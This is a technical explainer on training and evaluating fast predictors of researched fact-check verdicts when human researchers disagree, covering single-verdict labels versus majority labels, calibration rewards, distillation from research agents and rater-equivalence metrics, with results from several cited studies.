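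The team also simulated panels of 5, 10, 25 and 50 people per picture. At every size, training on one of the panel's labels at a time gave a lower loss than training on the panel's shares (0.560 compared with 0.586 for panels of five). Both methods minimize the same expected loss, so better labels can't explain the difference. The changing labels may have kept the network from fitting the quirks of a small panel too closely. The gains were larger where the panel's shares were further from the full group's, which fits this explanation.

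The evidence for an advantage is weak, though. Each setting had only five repetitions, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The loss for training on shares also rose from 0.539 with 25 labels to 0.563 with 50, although more labels should have lowered it. Chance differences between runs were therefore probably about as large as the effect.

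### When the verdict never changes

With researched verdicts, a trainer usually can't afford to draw a new label for every epoch. One of Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments shows what happens when labels change less often:

| How long each sampled label stayed the same | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 0.503 |
| 5 epochs | 0.546 |
| 10 epochs | 0.605 |
| 50 epochs | 0.669 |

Every slower schedule gave a higher loss than redrawing the labels every epoch, in all five repetitions. Training lasted 200 epochs, so even the schedule in the last row probably gave the network about four draws per picture. A label that never changed would presumably have led to an even higher loss.

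This is consistent with the derivation, which averages over possible draws for the same question. Once a trainer has drawn one verdict and kept it, the network minimises its training loss on that question by giving that verdict a probability of 100%. A large network can do this by memorising the verdict. During the first epoch, every verdict is new to the network, so each training step is right on average. In later epochs, the forecast for a question already reflects its verdict, and further training pushes the forecast towards certainty.

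Memorising would make predictions worse in the running example. Suppose a predictor gives each new claim the verdict of the most similar training claim, with full confidence. Two claims that look alike have different verdicts 21% of the time, so the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.211. This is twice the expected score of a predictor that always reports 88%, which is 0.1056. The memorising predictor's expected log loss is infinite.

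The averaging therefore has to come from different but similar questions. This requires that the predictor can't easily memorise individual claims, or that it is trained for few enough epochs that it doesn't. A sensible rule is to hold out some of the training claims and stop when the log loss on their verdicts begins to rise. One verdict per held-out claim is enough, because the expected loss on single verdicts ranks forecasts in the same order as the loss on distributions of verdicts.

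Label smoothing mixes each label with an equal chance of every answer, which discourages extreme forecasts. Randomly drawn verdicts already have the correct average, so smoothing them would distort the predictor's forecasts. With two possible answers and 20% smoothing, a predictor that should report 88% would learn to report 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 80%.

The people who labelled CIFAR-10H disagreed about what the same blurry pictures showed, so their disagreement is judge variance. The blur is also present in the network's input, so the network can learn which pictures divide people. A claim's wording, however, may not show that an obscure document refutes it. The equivalence and the danger of memorising also apply to researched verdicts, since neither depends on why people disagree. The particular losses don't apply, and there is no reason to expect a fast predictor to recognise disputed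 claims as well as a network recognises blurry pictures.

### The cost of majority labels

Other experiments have measured what trainers lose by reducing several answers to a majority label. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on three collections: a selection of CIFAR-10H pictures that included many disputed ones, texts that people had rated for politeness, and ChaosNLI. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

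| Collection | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, distributions | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |

Training on distributions reduced the KL divergence by 32%, 16% and 13%. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but these three figures average about 20%.) Accuracy improved significantly only on ChaosNLI. Training on majority labels led to earlier overfitting on all three collections, as the loss on held-out examples began to rise sooner than it did with distributions.

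Smoothing majority labels gives only part of the benefit of training on distributions. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a larger language model on ChaosNLI and got a KL divergence of 0.226 with majority labels, 0.175 with the best amount of smoothing, and 0.136 with distributions. Smoothing made the model less confident about everything, but no better at identifying which sentence pairs people disagreed about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was at most 0.49 with smoothing, about the same as with unsmoothed majority labels, and 0.64 with distributions.

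Kohli's results also show how an evaluation can favour the wrong model. The calibration error against majority labels was 0.036 for the model trained on majorities and 0.098 for the one trained on distributions. If 62% of people choose an answer, a model that gives it a probability of 62% counts as underconfident by this measure, because the majority answer is scored as certain.

Comparing old labels with new distributions can exaggerate the benefit of distributions, because asking more people also corrects mistakes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They had 480 people relabel images of handwritten digits and of artificial, deliberately ambiguous ones, with an average of six people per image. For each digit from 0 to 9, people said whether the image showed it or answered "unsure".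 The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the artificial ones.

The team then trained three networks on the original labels, the new majorities and the new distributions. On artificial digits that everyone labelled the same way, replacing the original labels with the new majorities raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, and using distributions added another 4 to 7. On disputed digits, the new majorities raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, and distributions added another 4 to 6. For the most accurate of the three networks, distributions also reduced the KL divergence on disputed digits from 0.91 to 0.48, but hardly changed it on undisputed ones.

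These studies show that a trainer who has several verdicts on a question shouldn't reduce them to a majority if the target is the distribution. They didn't test single verdicts, so they don't show that single verdicts are inadequate. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), an extensive 2025 comparison found that two simple methods, training on the full distribution and treating each person's answer as a separate example, beat more complex ones. The derivation explains why both can work. If some questions have more verdicts than others, the trainer should weight each of a question's K verdicts by 1/K, so that the most heavily researched questions don't dominate training.

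### Reinforcement learning and human disagreement

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. Many are trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The calculation with π suggests that this reward could make a model worse at representing disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* by comparing reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, in five sizes. The models predicted what share of people would label a text as hateful or as expressing a certain kind of emotion, or would prefer one chatbot response to another.

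The reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the human shares in 62% of the comparisons on randomly chosen texts, but in only 18% on texts that strongly divided people. Making the reasoning models reason for longer rarely helped. Chat models usually did better on the divisive texts when they reasoned step by step, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. In the 40 cases of disagreement between the two kinds of model that the team read, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way.

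This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the reward caused the difference. Ni and colleagues compared finished models, all now old, that also differed in other parts of their training. Four of the five reasoning models were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's output, so their results are evidence about imitation as much as reinforcement learning. The result also depends on the comparison. On all five datasets, the reasoning models' average error on the divisive texts was higher than that of chat models that reasoned step by step. But when the prompt included no examples, it was lower on four of the five datasets than that of chat models that answered immediately.

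In 98% of the comparisons on divisive texts, asking a model directly for the share of people who would choose a label worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels outperformed every prompted model on several datasets, including all the emotion datasets.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) provide other evidence from medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. They trained one model to give a single diagnosis and another to list three different ones, rewarding each correct item. Thirty diagnoses from the first model included about four different ones on average, while thirty from the second included about eight. The second model's diagnoses also included more correct ones, so it wasn't only adding random guesses. Both models started from the same base model, so this is better evidence that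 rewarding a single answer narrows the range of answers a model gives.

### Rewards that include a Brier term

The reward can ask for a probability as well as an answer. In the method of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence c, and its reward is

R = m − (c − m)²

where m is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. If an answer matches with probability p, the best confidence is c = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model should choose the most likely answer and state its true probability. On a refuted claim, "true" with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while "false" with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

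Both parts of the reward are necessary, because with only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss can cause the same problem. If the most likely answer has a 50% chance of matching, its expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an absurd answer with zero confidence would get 0. A predictor that only states the probability of "true" can safely use log loss, because it doesn't choose which answer is scored.

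Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs of text, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term to the reward cut the calibration error to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

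The improvement was smaller on other kinds of question, where the calibration error was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the Brier term. The training questions also differ from the refuted claims, because the remaining paragraphs showed that something was missing.

Accuracy can fall more than these results suggest. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the method on mathematics problems with three models. Calibration improved each time, but accuracy was 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary reward. The proof applies to the best possible model under the reward, which training may not produce. Lee and Lee's method, which also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning, reduced the losses to between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

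Damani and colleagues used questions with one correct answer, so the model's confidence was its chance of being right. The same reward would teach the model to predict the share of researchers who would agree with its answer if each label were a researched verdict drawn at random. Ni and colleagues treat calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities, which is true when the label is always the majority's verdict. A model can then be perfectly calibrated against the labels while giving 100% to an answer that 40% of people reject. Using single verdicts as labels removes this gap, but a calibrated model could still report 88% for every claim if 88% were the overall rate of agreement with its answers.

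When there are more than two possible verdicts, the model can state a probability for each. Puri and colleagues tested a reward for this and found that, on difficult questions, the model made the probabilities of its three answers add up to 100% even though all three were often wrong. This weakness shouldn't matter for a fixed list of verdicts, because those probabilities ought to add up to 100%.

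Several newer methods have a language model answer the same question many times and reward it for matching the share of people who gave each answer. *MaD-RL* (2026) samples a group of answers, compares the frequency of each category with a target distribution, and combines the result with a reward for correctness. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) rewards agreement with the distribution of annotators' labels, and *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) turns the gaps between human and model frequencies into a reward for each answer. These methods suit simulated survey respondents, whose answers should vary. A fast predictor can instead state a probability, which the trainer can score against one verdict without first estimating how people's verdicts on that question are distributed.

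### Distilling slow reasoning

Another way to build a fast predictor is distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce the answers of a slow one. The trainer might have an AI research agent investigate each claim several times, take its most common answer as the label, and train the fast model to give that answer immediately.

Training a fast model on a slow model's most common answer works well when the slow model's mistakes are scattered. In arithmetic, the slow model may make a different mistake each time, so the right answer is often the most common one. But when a document refutes a claim, every run that misses the document makes the same mistake, so the fast model would usually learn the wrong answer even if one run had found the document. Pooling what the runs found would avoid this, as it would with human researchers.

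If the target is the verdict distribution, the trainer should keep the share of runs that gave each verdict, or the agent's stated probability. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three language models for the probability of each label on news sentences and online comments, then compared these probabilities with people's votes. In all six comparisons, the probabilities were closer to the vote shares than the models' most likely labels were. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, the distance from the vote shares was 0.130 for the probabilities and 0.259 for the most likely labels, where 0 means identical.

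But an agent's distribution is still not the researchers' distribution. Pavlovic and colleagues studied artificial digits whose original labels came from another model's probabilities. A network trained on those labels matched them on 88% of the disputed images but matched the human majority on only 56%. In another network, the correlation between confidence and people's uncertainty was −0.72 after training on human distributions and only −0.10 after training on the labelling model's. The labelling model was a simple digit classifier. A modern research agent may come closer to human judgment, but the trainer has to check this against human verdicts.

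A trainer can also use those verdicts to correct the agent's labels. Wang and Li used the language models' output to estimate how the labels varied between groups of texts, such as left-wing and centrist news. Without human labels, probabilities gave more accurate estimates than single labels in only five of nine comparisons. After correction with a few hundred human judgments, probabilities were more accurate in all nine. With 1,300 human verdicts, the trainer could similarly train the fast model on the agent's probabilities, then fine-tune it on the human verdicts with log loss.

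## Checking a trained predictor

Each of the 100 test claims in the sample budget has five verdicts. A trainer can score the predictor against each verdict separately or, as is usual, against the majority of the five. Resnick and colleagues argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that scoring against the majority is usually a mistake.

### One researcher at a time

Their argument depends on two properties of a task. A task has objectivity if each question has a correct answer regardless of what people think. It has equanimity if a mistake does the same harm on an obvious question as on a borderline one. If either property is missing, they define a predictor's utility as its average score against a randomly chosen person:

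utility = Mean[Σ_v p(v | x) · score(prediction, v)]

They call this the subjective utility model. As in training, one verdict per question is enough for an unbiased estimate. If a question has several verdicts, the trainer should score the predictor against each one and average the scores to reduce noise.

Scoring predictors against a majority verdict instead of one person's verdict changes their expected scores and can reverse the ranking of two predictors. Suppose 90% of people would answer "yes" to 35% of the questions, and 30% would answer "yes" to the rest. A predictor that always answers "yes" agrees with a random person 51% of the time, and one that always answers "no" agrees 49% of the time. Against the majority verdict of three random people, the figures are 48% and 52%, so the predictor that always answers "no" now ranks higher.

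Scoring against majority verdicts also rewards overconfidence, as training on them does. If each person has a 70% chance of judging a claim refuted, a forecast of 78% scores better against three-person majorities than a forecast of 70%. This scoring makes sense only when the predictor is meant to forecast the panel's ruling.

### Rater equivalence

A Brier score of 0.10 means little without a comparison. Resnick and colleagues therefore calculate a classifier's rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgment scores as well as the classifier. They set aside one person's labels and score the classifier against them. They then score panels of one other person, two others, and so on against the same labels, combining the judgments within each larger panel. The panel scores form a "power curve", and the rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the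 classifier's score. A value of 1.96 means the classifier scores as well as asking two people about 96% of the items and one person about the rest.

A poor method of combining the panel's labels makes the classifier look better. Resnick and colleagues use the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, which learns from the other items in the collection. If 90% of other items with two positive labels and one negative got a positive label next, it forecasts a 90% chance of another positive for an item with those three labels. They proved that, with enough items, no other way of combining the labels gets a better expected score under a proper scoring rule.

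In the running example, panels combined in this way would have these expected Brier scores against another researcher's verdict:

| Researchers in the panel | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.089 |
| Unlimited | 0.084 |

A predictor that reports 88% "true" for every claim scores 0.106, so its rater equivalence is zero. If we instead measured accuracy and combined the panel by majority vote, this predictor would rank above a panel of any finite size, even though it can't tell any two claims apart. Its most likely answer is always "true", which matches 88% of verdicts, and no finite panel reaches 88% because its majority verdict is sometimes "false".

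Resnick and colleagues applied their method to three earlier studies, the first of which evaluated a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The classifier's rater equivalence was 4.24, and 7.63 after they recalibrated its probabilities, but the uncertainty was large because the power curve is nearly flat there. The original evaluation, which treated the majority verdict of ten people as the truth, had found that the classifier's performance fell between that of groups of three and five people.

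The second classifier, which estimated how credible people would find news events, had a rater equivalence of only 0.48. It sorted events into four groups, but the share of people who rated an event "certainly accurate" ranged only from 78% to 83% across the groups. The third study used votes on Reddit to predict which of two images people would prefer. The votes had a rater equivalence of 2.39, although most images had received hundreds or thousands of them. When the team used the panel's raw vote shares as the forecast, the rater equivalence rose to 11.41, because a single vote then produced a nearly certain forecast.

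### When the raters miss the same evidence

If a task has both objectivity and equanimity, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against the correct answers. If nobody has those answers, they conclude that no way of using human labels is theoretically justified. They consider such cases uncommon, but the newspaper deciding which claims to publish faces one. It loses the same amount from publishing a false claim whether or not most researchers would have caught it, and it has no list of correct answers.

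Larger panels help only when most people are right. In a simulation by Resnick and colleagues, a classifier was correct on 99% of items, while people were wrong on 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones. The classifier's measured accuracy was 74% against one person and 88% against five-person majorities, and it would approach 99% with larger panels. On the refuted claims, 70% of researchers are wrong, so larger panels make the score a worse measure of accuracy. Scoring against one researcher at a time doesn't solve this, since always answering "true" scores 88% and giving the full-information verdicts scores only 72%.

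Rater equivalence has the same weakness, but recalibration can partly correct it. A predictor that gives the full-information verdict with full confidence has a Brier score of 0.28 against single verdicts, which is worse than a panel of zero researchers. Recalibrating it on researchers' verdicts would turn each "false" into a 70% chance that a researcher says "true", and its score would improve to 0.084, as good as an unlimited panel. A large improvement after recalibration therefore suggests that the predictor has useful information but predicts a different target. This works only because some researchers find the document. If none did, recalibration would turn every answer into "true" and hide what the predictor had learned.

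*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* applied rater equivalence to researched verdicts. Four journalists researched the same articles as the crowdworkers, and the study measured how closely the verdicts of panels from each group correlated with those of a journalist outside the panel. The table gives the number of crowdworkers needed to match panels of journalists.

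| What the crowdworkers did | One journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only read the article | 7.7 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Searched for evidence | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Reviewed shared links | 3.8 | 13.6 | More than 54 |

Individual workers did about equally well whether they searched or reviewed shared links, but large panels did better when each member searched separately. The researchers suggest that the shared links led people to make the same mistakes. They describe each judgment as the sum of the truth, an offset shared by the group, and individual noise. Averaging many judgments removes the noise but leaves the offset.

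The journalists may have an offset too. It took about seven liberal workers who searched to match three journalists, and even 18 conservative workers weren't enough. The study couldn't show whether the liberal workers judged the articles better or shared a bias with the journalists. The same problem arises when most researchers miss a document, because a predictor scores better if it repeats their mistake.

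Newer tests for replacing human annotators with language models don't avoid this problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge (2025)* compares the model with each annotator in turn and supports replacement if the model beats at least half of them. *AltRA-Test (2026)* replaces one person's label on each item with the model's and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall meaningfully. It doesn't require the same people to label every item, and about 100 items are often enough. The result can depend on whether the trainer measures percentage agreement or kappa, since the two can rank predictors differently.

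### Calibration when people disagree

As Kohli's results showed, calibration error penalises forecasts that accurately report disagreement when the majority label is treated as the correct answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues had already shown this on ChaosNLI in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They scored an ideal classifier that reported the exact share of people who chose each label. Its most likely answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was much lower because people disagreed. Its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary language model.

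The same thing happens in the running example. A predictor that outputs a 70% chance of "true" for the refuted claims and 100% for the others has a calibration error of 0.12 against modal verdicts and zero against single verdicts. If it instead outputs 100% for every claim, its error is zero against modal verdicts and 0.12 against single verdicts.

Adjusting a predictor to fit majority labels can therefore worsen its calibration against individual labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by dividing its logits by one number, the temperature. In an artificial example where one group of items had labels split 70% to 30%, fitting the temperature to majority labels reduced the calibration error against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the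 error against individual labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

The remedy needs only one label per item. When Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature of one of their networks to majority labels for the CIFAR-10H photographs, its error against individual labels was 4.3%. Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen person's label per picture reduced the error to about 1.5%, the same as fitting it to the full distribution of labels. More flexible adjustments fitted to majority labels didn't help, so the problem was the use of majority labels. A trainer can likewise fit the temperature to single verdicts on held-out claims.

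A predictor that reports 88% for every claim can be perfectly calibrated against single verdicts, so a good calibration score isn't enough. The next check is to compare its forecast for each question with that question's verdict distribution.

### Comparing forecasts with verdict distributions

A predictor's accuracy against the majority verdict is a poor guide to how well it matches the spread of verdicts. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 online comments that five people had rated for severity as cyberbullying. Two versions of the same model, one trained on majority labels and the other on the distributions of ratings, had similar F1 scores against the majority labels (0.685 and 0.696). Their Brier scores against the distributions, where lower is better, were 0.294 and 0.155. Recalibrating the first model on the distributions, without retraining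 it, improved its Brier score to 0.144.

These scores can't reach zero, because five labels are only a sample of what people would say. Bisharat and colleagues estimated that even a perfect model would score 0.069. With five verdicts per claim in the running example, the lowest possible Brier score against the observed shares is 0.084 / 5 = 0.017. A predictor that reports 88% for every claim would score 0.038, and the difference, 0.022, is the grouping loss.

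Baan and colleagues recommend total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of each answer. For their language model, temperature scaling cut the usual calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the average total variation only from 0.26 to 0.22. It corrected some of the worst forecasts but worsened some that had been nearly perfect. They also compare the entropy of the two distributions, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread, and check whether the model ranks the answers as people do.

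For verdicts on an ordered scale, such as PolitiFact's six ratings, the Wasserstein distance is more informative because it measures both how much probability has to move and how far. Confusing "true" with "mostly true" therefore counts as a smaller error than confusing "true" with "false". *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives (2025)*, which describes a contest for models that learn from disagreement, used this distance for ordered scales and the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation, for some of the other data.

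Absolute differences can mislead when there are only a few verdicts per question. If the underlying share of "true" verdicts is 70% and the test has five verdicts, a forecast of 80% has a lower expected absolute error than a forecast of 70% (0.167 compared with 0.173). The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, so it is safer for the sample budget's test set.

Averages can also hide poor performance on disputed questions, so Pavlovic and colleagues report results separately for items on which everyone agreed and items on which people differed. When each question has only a few verdicts, the trainer shouldn't use the same ones to group the questions and to score the forecasts. If the correct forecast for a refuted claim is that 70% of researchers will say "true", five researchers will all say "true" 17% of the time by chance, and the forecast will then look too low. In the remaining cases, the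 average share of "true" verdicts is 64%, so the forecast will look too high. The trainer can avoid this by grouping the claims by two of the verdicts and scoring the forecasts against the other three.

### A test with three targets

To test whether a predictor matches the verdict on all the evidence, which the earlier checks don't show, the trainer can merge the evidence that the five researchers found on each test claim and have new judges rule on it. The trainer then separately reports the predictor's agreement with single verdicts, with the most common verdict, and with the verdict on the merged evidence.

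The table gives the expected results for the running example. It uses the majority verdict of five researchers in place of the modal verdict. The pool contains the decisive document for 83% of the refuted claims.

| Predictor's answers | Single verdicts | Majority of five | Pooled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" for all 100 claims | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| "False" for 10 of the refuted claims | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
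| "False" for all 40 refuted claims | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| "False" for 10 claims chosen at random | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

High agreement with the first two targets and low agreement with the third means the predictor has learned to reproduce researchers' oversights. A new version that agrees less with all three targets is worse. A version that agrees less with single verdicts but more with the pooled-evidence verdicts is probably using information that most researchers lack.

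With 100 claims, each agreement figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Comparing two versions on the same claims is more precise, because only the claims they answer differently matter. If they differ on 10 refuted claims, the pool should support the better-informed version on about eight of them.

Agreement counts only the most likely answer, so it doesn't reveal that a predictor has learned to recognise the refuted claims if it still reports 70% "true" for them. Brier scores do:

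| Forecast of "true" | Brier score, single verdicts | Brier score, full-information verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 88% for every claim | 0.106 | 0.318 |
| 60% for every claim | 0.184 | 0.240 |
| 70% for the refuted claims, 100% for the rest | 0.084 | 0.196 |
| 0% for the refuted claims, 100% for the rest | 0.280 | 0 |

Lowering every forecast from 88% to 60% improves the score against full-information verdicts and worsens it against single verdicts, even though the predictor has learned nothing about any particular claim. To rule out such a uniform shift, the trainer should compare the average forecast for claims that the pool refutes with the average for the rest. The two averages will be the same if the predictor can't distinguish the two groups.

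The pool can also be wrong. If the predictor confidently answers "false" and the pool supports "true", the predictor's answer may come from a training document that all five researchers missed. Another researcher should search again for evidence on those claims, without seeing the predictor's answers. The same researcher should also recheck some claims on which the predictor and the pool agree, because correcting only the disagreements would bias the results in the predictor's favour.

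### Signs of a wrong target

One warning sign is confidence near 100% on questions that split researchers. A predictor may have learned this from majority labels or from a reward for matching the verdict. Language models that weren't trained on the spread of verdicts may also give little indication of disagreement. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science (2026)* compared six models' stated confidence with how much five people disagreed about the politeness of 498 texts. No correlation was stronger than 0.14, and the only statistically significant ones were positive, meaning slightly higher confidence where people disagreed more.

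A test of the predictor's confidence is unfair if the questions were chosen because researchers disagreed about them, since even a calibrated predictor will sometimes be confident about a question that turns out to be disputed. The trainer should instead choose questions by their forecasts. For example, if the trainer takes 100 claims that the predictor gave a 99% chance of "true" and collects one new verdict on each, about one verdict should be "false". A dozen "false" verdicts would show that the predictor is overconfident.

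Agreement above the calculated ceiling is another warning sign. In the running example, the ceiling for single verdicts is 88%. On 100 claims, 93% agreement could be luck, but 97% probably isn't. The training data may have included the test verdicts, for example in a published fact-check. Testing the predictor on claims that nobody had checked before its training data ended would help show whether it did.

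Verdicts that aren't independent can have the same effect. Suppose a predictor has memorised one researcher's verdict on each claim, and the test uses a second researcher's verdicts on the same claims. The predictor would match 83% of the test verdicts if the second researcher worked independently, but 92% if the second researcher copied half of the first one's verdicts. Keeping all the verdicts on a claim in the same set, whether training or test, prevents this. A score below the 88% ceiling doesn't prove that the verdicts are independent, because the second researcher could copy about 29% of them before the score reached the ceiling.

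A third sign is that the predictor's score falls when researchers get more time. Suppose extra time raises the probability of finding the decisive document from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of verdicts matched by a predictor that always answers "true" would fall from 88% to 76%, while the share matched by one that gives the full-information verdicts would rise from 72% to 84%. The fall doesn't matter if the goal is to predict what researchers conclude in the original amount of time, but it is a serious problem if people use the predictor's answers in place of research.

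Brier scores need more care here, because extra time can also make researchers disagree more. If a predictor reports 88% for every claim, its score would worsen from 0.106 to 0.197. A predictor that can't tell the claims apart can't avoid most of that change, since even the correct new forecast of 76% would score 0.182. The other 0.014 comes from forecasting the wrong share.

The trainer can run this check on a small part of the test set by giving a second group of researchers several times as long. It would be cheaper to have the original researchers continue, as Evans and colleagues did when they recorded each person's answer at three time limits. But people who have already given a verdict may be reluctant to change it, so a stable score would be less reassuring.
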